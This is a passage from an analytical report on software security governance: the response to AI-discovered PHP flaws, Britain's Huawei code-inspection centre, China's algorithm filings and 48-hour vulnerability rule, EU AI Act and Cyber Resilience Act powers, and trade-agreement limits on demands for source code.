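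Writing for the distributor Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not override a process based on people and trust. Madhavapeddy puts more weight on speed. The PHP case gives some support to both views, because the participants needed trust to keep the secret for ten weeks and speed once it was out. They would have been better prepared if they had packaged the release before telling the wider group.

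### Whether October was an overreaction

Greig reports that hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) writes that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that limited access to their sites, and asks whether October was a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

The critics can point out that no mass compromise has been confirmed. The most alarming demonstration, an attack with default settings, also applied to one way of running PHP. Another common setup needed a suitable route through the website's own code. Some of the strongest language came from OpenAI, which has a stake in the matter. It calls the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and says that AI found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The known harm does not yet support the first claim, and Amazon's early sighting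 casts some doubt on the second.

Emergency patching also has risks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. In one week in November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others had outages, which suggests that hurried patches were breaking systems. Organisations that treat every critical flaw as an emergency will make more mistakes of this kind.

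But the response may be why there were few known break-ins. On the morning of 21 October, website owners knew that an attacker might take over their servers without a password, that attack attempts had begun, and that copies of the fix were already available for study. Going offline for a few hours was reasonable for a site that held sensitive data and had no other protection, but harder to justify for one behind a filter that already blocked the attack. Many owners, though, could not tell how well such a filter worked.

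The danger also lasts much longer than a day for anyone who cannot update. Greig cites a VirusTotal analysis that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which ran versions too old to receive a patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get one. PHP's decision not to rush the third fix suggests a good rule, which is to reserve emergency releases for flaws that attackers can use under common settings and to give owners of other systems a simple protective step until the next routine update.

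## The British centre that inspected Huawei's source code

Anyone can search PHP's public source code for flaws, but makers of telecoms equipment usually keep their code secret, so a government that distrusts a supplier has to negotiate for access. Huawei, a Chinese company, had equipment in most of Britain's large phone and broadband networks. From 2010 it let a team at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examine its code for the British government. The team's work is unusually well documented because a supervisory board published a report on it every year from 2015 to 2021.

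### Huawei's money and GCHQ's instructions

Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network, and it later supplied Vodafone, O2, Sky and others. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, the company and the government agreed in 2010 on a way to manage the security risk, and the centre opened that November. Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, but the centre's first duty was to satisfy GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over GCHQ's role.

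The staff had to be British nationals with Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. Getting it typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. Some resigned when they saw the questionnaire. In 2017 three recruits failed the vetting and had to leave, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The centre still grew from 25 people in 2014 to 39 at the end of 2019. Its first managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, and a panel from GCHQ and Huawei chose the second, who came from Microsoft.

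An obvious objection to the centre is that Huawei was paying the people who inspected its code. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee called for an urgent review of the centre and for GCHQ to oversee it more closely. The government set up the oversight board early in 2014. A GCHQ director chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came mostly from government departments, with one executive each from BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the decision when members disagreed.

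The government also paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year. The auditors checked budgets, hiring and cooperation, and left the quality of the technical work to GCHQ. They never found a major problem, but they did find smaller lapses. Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without asking the centre's managers, and in 2019 three reports on minor defects reached Huawei before the NCSC or the phone companies had formally received them.

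The board's published reports are better evidence of independence. They were very damaging to Huawei, and every board member agreed to them, including the Huawei executives.

### How an inspection worked

The board's reports describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The NCSC, the phone companies and the centre agreed which products to inspect, and the NCSC approved the list. It wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.
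2. Huawei delivered the source code and the equipment to the centre. The building had to meet the government's security standards and also Huawei's standards for protecting its trade secrets.
3. Analysts ran automated tools over the code. Some searched for known vulnerabilities, and others traced how data from outside could reach risky parts of the program. The analysts then studied the most suspicious parts themselves.
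4. They tested the product alone or in a copy of a phone company's network.
5. They assessed how serious each defect was and reported it to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time.
6. Separately, they tried to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

The centre's disclosure was tiered. The code stayed in a secure building, the phone companies learned about defects in their own equipment, and the public got the overall findings without details that would help an attacker. Huawei was not the first to learn of defects, as the maker would be in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If a defect was nationally significant, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details until the phone companies had protected themselves. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that it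 did so in 2019.

The centre completed 5 product inspections in 2014 and 42 in 2019. It also inspected a few whole networks each year. Huawei made the job harder by giving its customers different versions of the same product. In 2019 four phone companies were using five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one.

### Matching the code to the network

A phone company installs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If the inspectors find nothing wrong in the source code for a base station, but somebody at the factory adds 20 lines before compiling it, the base station will contain code that the inspectors have never seen.

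To rule this out, the inspectors can compile their own copy and compare it with the binary in the network. If the two files match, the binary was built from the code the inspectors read. If there are many differences, most may be harmless, such as the date of compilation, but the inspectors have to explain them before they can exclude a hidden addition. The NCSC therefore wanted the binaries to be equivalent, meaning that any differences were easy to explain, but did not insist that they be identical.

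This check depends on a repeatable build, in which the same code, tools and settings give the same result every time. Huawei's builds were not repeatable. The centre first tried to match a product in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply all of the code and finished sending replacements the following year. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

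Even with the full code, the centre could not reproduce the binaries. In the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board listed the causes:

- The computers that Huawei used for compiling were not clean at the start. Many held files from earlier builds, which could end up in the new one.
- Huawei used outdated compilers and other tools. Some did not give the same output twice, and some changed their output according to settings on the machine.
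- Components with the same version number could contain significantly different code.

The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. Engineers on both sides then worked hard on four trial products. By mid-2018 they could rebuild one of them reliably, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on software the companies did not have.

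By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, and Huawei promised to make matching possible for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The matches were progress because they showed that the centre had inspected those products. But Huawei had achieved them through a special project for Britain, not by changing how it normally built software, so the NCSC doubted that the progress would last.

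A match also says nothing about quality. It shows that the inspectors read the right code, including all of its defects.

### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

The inspectors' most striking example came from the software for a 4G base station. It used OpenSSL, a free library of encryption code that often handles data from untrusted sources and therefore needs prompt updates. The HCSEC Oversight Board compared two major versions of the base station's software, the second of which was meant to include all of Huawei's improvements:

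| OpenSSL code in the product | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |
| Fragments | From 10 releases | From 10 releases |

When someone finds a flaw in OpenSSL, its maintainers publish a fix. To apply it, Huawei had to find every affected copy among 70 full copies and 304 partial ones, and its engineers had also modified some of the files. The later version was much tidier, but it still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly known vulnerabilities, some of which dated from 2006 and had been available for attackers to read about for more than a decade.

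The centre also counted how often the program used unsafe functions to copy data in memory. Unlike safe functions, these do not check that the data fits into the space reserved for it, so an attacker may be able to send an overlong message and overwrite something important. On a part of the base station that handled untrusted traffic, about 11% of the direct calls to functions that copy blocks of memory were unsafe, as were 22% of those that copy text and 9% of those that format it. Huawei's own rules prohibited the unsafe functions. In some places a programmer had defined a function with "safe" in its name that simply called the unsafe version, so anyone who searched the code for unsafe functions would have missed the calls to it.

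The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies in 2018 and considerably more in 2019. The NCSC put the increase down to better inspection and a few very badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had got worse. A count of reported flaws is a poor measure of a product's quality because it also depends on how thoroughly people inspect it.

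In its first report, the board concluded that the centre was doing enough to control the risks. From 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance", partly because nobody could yet confirm that the inspected code was the code running on the networks, and partly because of how Huawei managed its software. Even this assurance depended on the inspectors' detailed knowledge of the equipment already in use, and the NCSC expected new products to be harder to manage.

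### What Huawei promised and what it fixed

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". It had asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station, and Huawei's answer mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible plan for the $2 billion.

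A repair in 2019 shows why the HCSEC Oversight Board was sceptical. The centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and British phone companies had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei patched the flaws on time but also added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The NCSC had told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, but Huawei at first rewrote only part of it.

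Huawei did better with specific tasks in 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, as well as the remaining ones in the broadband equipment. It also made progress with many circuit boards that ran an old operating system from another supplier. Mainstream support for that system ended in 2020, and its design allowed a flaw in any program to expose everything else running on it. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with a further 35% in 2020. Another 23% reached the end of their supported life, which does not mean they were repaired, and 25% were still waiting.

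Yet the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software in 2020. Inspection worked well for getting known defects fixed, but it did much less to change how Huawei wrote its code. The company had customers all over the world, and the board had no authority over it outside Britain.

### Poor engineering and back doors

Much of the political worry about Huawei concerned back doors, which are hidden ways into a system put there on purpose. The NCSC attributed the defects to a lack of basic engineering competence, and said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. It said that many kinds of attacker could exploit the defects. As far as it knew, nobody had used the vulnerabilities found in 2019 against British networks.

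The misleadingly named "safe" functions come closest to deliberate concealment. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers used them to hide bad practice instead of fixing it. That would be dishonest, but trying to get past an internal check is different from trying to let in a spy.

The reports are strong evidence of poor engineering but only weak evidence that there were no back doors. For years the inspectors did not have all the code, and they could not match any product's source code to its binary until shortly before the 2018 report. A deliberate flaw can also look just like a mistake, and it is easier to hide in a program that has hundreds of mistakes. Whether a flaw is deliberate matters less to a phone company than it might seem, because an attacker can use an accidental flaw just as well.

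### What the inspections changed and what sanctions changed

The NCSC learned enough from the inspections to demand specific repairs, and phone companies learned things about their own equipment that they could hardly have found out otherwise. The findings did not lead the government to exclude Huawei. In January 2020, months after the worst findings became public, it set out conditions under which phone companies could use high-risk suppliers. For Huawei, one condition was that the centre's work continued.

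The policy changed in July 2020, after the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made products that relied on American technology. The British government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027, and the NCSC advised them to stop buying certain products. The board had no part in the decisions. The American rules explain the change better than the quality of Huawei's code, which had not suddenly become worse between January and July.

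The sanctions mattered in Britain partly because they threatened to make inspection less effective. Huawei was already replacing American components in its products, and the centre expected to need more work on hardware to be as confident about the new designs as it had been about the old ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board explains that the NCSC changed its advice because it feared the new rules would leave it and the centre unable to give enough assurance about some products.

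US trade restrictions also hindered the inspectors. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist, and because the centre belonged to that company, it had trouble buying testing tools and equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but still belonged to the Huawei group.

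The limits of relying on agreement became clear in the same year. A contractual problem restricted the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to inspect, and the board insisted that this must not happen. Huawei also missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested, though the board thought this did no harm. A law with powers to demand code would depend less on the supplier's cooperation.

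### The centre since 2021

The public now knows much less about the centre. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve the annual report. The government later closed the oversight board. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

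Those arrangements may be stronger, but outsiders cannot tell without published findings. The board had repeatedly decided that its reports needed no confidential annex, so it is hard to argue that publication was impossible. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a summary of company filings, lists the centre's company as active, with accounts up to the end of 2024 and a routine filing in December 2025. These filings do not show how many products the company inspects or whether it can still match them to the networks.

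British policy has meanwhile moved further towards excluding risky technology suppliers. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes late amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers new powers to restrict them.

### Inspection rooms at Microsoft and Kaspersky

Other companies have let governments see their code without a permanent team like the one in Banbury. Microsoft's Government Security Program, started in 2003, lets participating governments examine the source code of Windows and other products, including at secure sites called transparency centres. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Visitors can read the code there, compile it and compare the result with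 the released product.

A visit of this kind costs a government much less than a standing team but is also likely to find less. The Banbury inspectors had years of experience with one company's products and wrote their own tools for them, yet they did not establish how badly Huawei managed its builds until 2016. Kaspersky's openness did not persuade the US government, which banned sales of its software in the United States in 2024. Inspectors reading today's code cannot tell what a company might put into a later update or what its home government might order it to do.

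Checking that the inspected version matches the one in use would be easier to apply to a trained AI model than reading source code. Inspectors could compare the hash of the weights file they examined with the hash of the file in use. But they could not search the weights for an unsafe function or an outdated library, so they would have to rely mainly on testing how the model behaves. Reading code would still be useful for the ordinary software around the model, such as the programs that control who can use it and what it can access.

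## Legal duties to give code and vulnerability reports to governments

Britain could inspect Huawei's code only because the company agreed. Laws in China and the European Union require companies to tell officials how certain algorithms work and to report certain software flaws. Chinese companies have to give more information, and sooner. Companies in both places worry about where their information will end up.

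### China's algorithm filings

Since March 2022, online services in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of the algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate what users see. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) require a company to file within ten working days of starting the service. A serious breach can bring a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

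When the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the first 30 filings in August 2022, news reports suggested that technology companies had handed over prized secrets. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* checked this against the manual for the online form, which asks for:

- the company's licence and number of monthly users
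- the product and its functions, each described in fewer than 500 characters
- the algorithm's type, version and launch date, with a description of up to 200 characters
- whether the algorithm uses biometric or identity data
- a security self-assessment
- the text that the company proposes to publish

The form also has sections on the algorithm's "tactics" and risks, which the manual doesn't show. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) says that companies must name every training dataset and its source, but Pekingnology notes that the form marks this part as optional.

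The manual contains no request for source code. Officials may still be able to get it through inspections, because companies must give inspectors the "necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance". Inspectors must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential.

Companies that offer large generative models to the public must also submit their rules for labelling data, their lists of blocked keywords and the questions they use to test the model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). They go through rounds of consultation and testing with the regulator's local office as well.

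Under the 2022 rules, companies file after launch, and officials must accept the filing if the documents are complete. In practice, the filing works more like a licence. Pi and colleagues report that companies without a filing number may be unable to launch, and that some app stores have removed their apps. But ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* notes that two leading experts on Chinese AI policy reached essentially opposite conclusions about whether generative AI companies need a licence or only have to register.

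### What the public can learn from the filings

The public part of a filing can contain almost no information. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches as the sum of "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity", multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. Unlike X's code, which let readers compare how much likes and replies counted, the entry gives no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether a search counts more than a comment.

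The entry for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, is more detailed. It lists the behaviour the app tracks, including clicks, viewing time, comments and purchases. It also says that the app adds some random videos and some on subjects the user seldom watches, so that people don't see only what they already like. A user could learn something from that, but the entry doesn't say how many such videos to expect.

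The filings are more informative together than individually. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 67% were for generative AI services and another 20% for companies that supply the technology behind them. Three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm. The AI company DeepSeek appeared in the filings in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. The regulator offers no searchable database, so researchers must download batches of Word documents and combine them.

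It is much less clear what officials learn from the confidential part. Pi and colleagues could not observe how the regulator checks submissions or whether it has enough experts to do so, and if nobody can check a self-assessment, making it longer adds little. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. That meeting took place in the system's first year, and the regulator has since handled thousands of filings.

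Britain's register of government algorithms has the opposite weakness, in that the public can search detailed records but nobody verifies them, and a department that ignores the rules faces no formal penalty. In 2022 two police forces registered a tool for predicting domestic abuse and promised to add an impact assessment before using it. By 2025 the record still had no assessment, and people could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. Outsiders could at least see that the assessment was missing, whereas only the regulator can notice if a Chinese company leaves something out of the confidential part of its filing.

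### Source code under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act allows officials to demand source code, but mostly as a last resort. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale obey the law, can demand it for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand it for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

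Article 74(13), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets a national authority see a high-risk system's source code if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

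Suppose the credit agency that scored Anna replaces its formula with a machine-learning model, and the authority suspects that the model treats older applicants unfairly. The authority would first read the technical documentation and examine the training data, both of which it can demand. It could then submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in age. If their scores differed for no good reason, the authority would have evidence of unfair treatment without seeing the code. It might need the code if the documentation described a correction for age but the tests suggested that the correction wasn't working.

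This order makes sense for machine learning, since the code would reveal little about what the model had learned. But a company that wants to keep its code secret could delay the process by arguing that one more test would be enough, because the Act sets no number of tests after which the authority may move on to the code.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it requested from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and must give its reasons. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Unlike a national authority, it need not show that testing has failed before it asks for code.

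Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it against attack and must delete it once they no longer need it. If a police or immigration authority developed a system itself, its documents stay on the authority's premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see them. These duties protect companies better than a promise of secrecy alone would, because deleted code cannot leak from an authority's computers.

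Neither power has had a real test yet. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. That year the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Until the requirements apply, a national authority can hardly show that it needs source code to check compliance with them.

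### China's 48-hour rule on vulnerabilities

China also requires companies to report software flaws, under rules that three government bodies issued in July 2021 and that took effect that September. A company doing business in China must report a vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's maker and the ministry. They also may not release code that demonstrates an attack, or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* confirms that the deadline still applies.

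Legal duties to report vulnerabilities to governments partly resemble coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but the government learns about every reported flaw while nearly all users are still exposed to it.

The Log4j case showed what the government expected. Log4j is a free library that many programs use to record events. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. He reported this on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December, and Apache released a fix at about the same time.

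White-hat researchers would consider that good practice. But the ministry learned of the flaw from someone else, and in late December it suspended a cyber-threat information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) documents the suspension using Chinese and international news reports. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

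Alibaba Cloud was probably allowed to tell Apache about the flaw, since the rules let researchers inform a product's maker abroad. Its offence was failing to tell the ministry. The company had not written Log4j, so the suspension suggested that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's software. If Alibaba Cloud had met the 48-hour deadline, the Chinese government would have learned of one of the most dangerous flaws in years about two weeks before users could fix it.

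### Whether the reports reach Chinese intelligence

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) uses public documents to trace where the reports go. The ministry must pass them to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to cyberattacks. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares reports with partner organisations, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and a military contractor that researchers have linked to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem.

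This shows that a route exists, but not that any particular report was passed along it and weaponized. Cary and Del Rosso could not see inside the ministry's platform, which only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can use.

There is better evidence of what China's Ministry of State Security does with flaws it receives directly, through a separate database that it runs. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates in that database with those in its American equivalent. It concluded in *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* that officials probably assessed serious flaws for their usefulness in operations before publishing them. The database's operators then changed the dates of at least 267 entries, according to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*, and it is hard to think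 of an innocent reason for the changes.

Cary and Del Rosso also calculated that 151 companies have promised to supply this database with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. They derived these figures from the minimum that the membership rules set for each company, not from a count of actual submissions.

In leaked chats, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed asking the police ministry for flaws that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. The researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen concluded that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

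Attempts to measure the effect of the 2021 rule are less convincing. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, meaning flaws for which no patch yet exists, and thought the rule was a likely cause. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* later counted twelve zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024 and ten during much of 2025. It suggested that China might be saving its best flaws for a crisis, which would explain the lower numbers. That may be true, but if a rise is taken to show that China is using the reports and a fall to show that it is storing them, the counts are weak evidence of the rule's effect. Recorded Future also acknowledges that outsiders see only some attacks.

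China's CNCERT/CC database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power stations. In 2022 it published ten. The rules allow it to publish a flaw once the maker releases a patch, so Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. One foreign company told them that it was submitting its own flaws to the ministry but getting no reports from it, and that reports from China had fallen sharply. This is only one company's account, and US sanctions had also discouraged some Chinese firms from reporting flaws to American ones.

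There is therefore strong evidence that Chinese intelligence exploits software flaws found by domestic researchers, but the evidence that it uses the compulsory reports is mostly circumstantial. Still, it would be surprising if an agency with this history ignored them.

The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, they can block an attack before a patch exists. The ministry helps the makers of some mobile apps with repairs. But the response to PHP's October release does not suggest that the rule has made Chinese networks quick to patch. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) cites figures from the internet-scanning company Censys showing that, a week after disclosure, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its exposed PHP services and China only 4%.

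### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a narrower reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026. It applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU and, in part, to organisations that support open-source projects. They must report a vulnerability only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

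Each report goes through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out three stages:

| Report | Deadline | Content for a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | That attackers are using a flaw, and where in the EU the product is sold |
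| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any protective steps |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | The flaw's severity and impact, what is known about the attacker, and the fix |

For severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports are confidential, although Brombach describes them as public. The manufacturer has a separate duty to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

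The Chinese and European rules would have treated the PHP flaws differently. On 11 August, the first researcher reported a working attack. A company in China that discovered the same flaw in its own product that day would have had to tell the ministry by 13 August. The European rule would not have required anyone to report the flaw then, because there was no sign that attackers knew of it.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. If a manufacturer had learned of it that day and treated it as reliable evidence, its early warning would have been due on 18 October and its notification on 20 October. The patch came out on 21 October, so the final report would have been due by 4 November. On this timeline, European officials would have known about the flaws for a few days before the patch, and Chinese officials for about ten weeks. A failed attempt might not count as exploitation,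 in which case the European deadlines would have been later.

The European system has little track record to judge it by. On 3 September, eight days before companies had to use the platform, Brombach wrote that it was not yet available. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. Manufacturers therefore had almost no time to practise with the real system. ENISA has not yet shown how many reports it receives or whether they help other countries respond sooner, which would be far more useful to know than the launch date.

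### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws

In an open letter in October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned EU lawmakers about an earlier draft of this duty. They argued that it would give dozens of government bodies a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws, which thieves could steal and governments could use for spying. They wanted a ban on using the list for intelligence, and a reporting deadline that started only when a fix was available.

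Secret information about software flaws can be stolen. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many computers lacked it, and in May attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, disrupting British hospitals. Companies' lists of flaws are targets too. Former employees told Reuters that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013.

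China's history is the best evidence for the fear that governments will use reported flaws for attacks, but Western governments also keep flaws secret. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares how China and the United States acquire zero-days, which it describes as a strategic resource. The United States mostly finds or buys its own and has an internal process for deciding which to report to vendors. A government can therefore stockpile flaws without a reporting law, but a law like China's supplies them without the expense of buying them, and includes flaws that their finders would never have sold.

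Keeping flaws secret is also becoming harder to justify because, as the PHP case suggests, AI makes it more likely that others will find the same flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret for a year risks an enemy finding it in that time.

Supporters of the European system have three main replies to these objections. The most persuasive is that it requires reports only of flaws that attackers already use. At least one attacker already knows about each flaw, and other victims urgently need a warning. This limit also keeps the store of reports small. Recorded Future counted 104 zero-days in use worldwide during much of 2025, a tiny fraction of the vulnerabilities that become public in a year. The comparison is rough, since manufacturers must also report older flaws that attackers use. Theft of the reports could still do harm by making a flaw known to one criminal group available to many. Manufacturers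 can also report other flaws voluntarily, which would make the store more valuable to steal.

Supporters also point out that the early reports contain little detail. Nobody has to submit source code or a working attack, and the 24-hour warning can be very short. This protects well against a reader who would need the technical details to build an attack, but less well against one with a capable AI model, which may need only the product's name and the type of flaw. The leaked posts about PHP contained little more than that, although the attack programs the PHP Foundation saw that evening did not work.

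The response team that first receives a report normally forwards it without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is sold, which for popular software means nearly all of them. In exceptional circumstances, such as when a maker and a researcher are still coordinating a fix, the team can wait under conditions set by Commission Delegated Regulation 2026/881. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA at first receives only notice that a report exists and general information about the product and the attack.

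These limits reduce the number of copies but leave much to the first team's judgment. The law also omits the ban on intelligence use that the specialists requested, so it relies on governments not to pass the reports they receive to their intelligence agencies. No theft or misuse of these reports is publicly known, but less than three months is too short a period to conclude much from that.

Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China's system. In American data from 2018 and 2019, the average time from report to patch was only nine days, so early reports would give the government little time to protect anyone. The government's store of reports would also be a major target for foreign intelligence. They prefer faster public identification of flaws, so that every security company can respond. The PHP repair took far longer than nine days, but even without a general reporting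 law, the participants could warn the organisations best placed to help.

### Trade agreements that limit demands for code

Trade agreements can limit a government's power to demand source code. Software companies fear that a country could make them hand over their code to enter its market and then pass it to a local competitor. The US, Mexico and Canada agreed to prevent this in Article 19.16 of the USMCA, their 2020 trade agreement. No member may require access to source code owned by a company from another member, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

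An exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. Giving the code to an official does not end its trade secret status.

A request like the one in Article 74(13) of the AI Act would probably fit this exception, because it concerns whether a particular system complies. A law requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling anything probably would not. Routine inspection of the kind that took place in Banbury is a less clear case, because a regulator could call it an inspection while the company could call it a condition of sale. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, avoids part of this problem because its ban applies only to mass-market software and not to software for critical infrastructure.

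Critics say such clauses prevent regulators from checking an algorithm until it has hurt someone and they have grounds to investigate. Supporters answer that the exception is wide enough, and that without the clause other countries could use safety as an excuse to take American technology. Both dangers are plausible, and the wording of the exception matters more than whether an agreement has a ban. An exception that clearly allowed inspections before sale would meet the critics' main objection and still forbid officials to share the code with local companies.

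The United States had promoted these bans for years, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in talks on digital commerce at the World Trade Organization. The US Trade Representative's office said countries needed room to work out their own policies on data and source code. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the committee that oversees trade, objected that the decision would leave a gap for China to fill. The text negotiators published in July 2024 had no source-code clause.

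Bilateral deals have continued to include them:

- Britain and India signed an agreement in July 2025 with a source-code clause. Indian critics complained that their government had long resisted such clauses and was giving up the power to require code in advance.
- The US agreement with Malaysia, signed in October 2025, bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. This returned the United States to roughly the position it had abandoned at the WTO.
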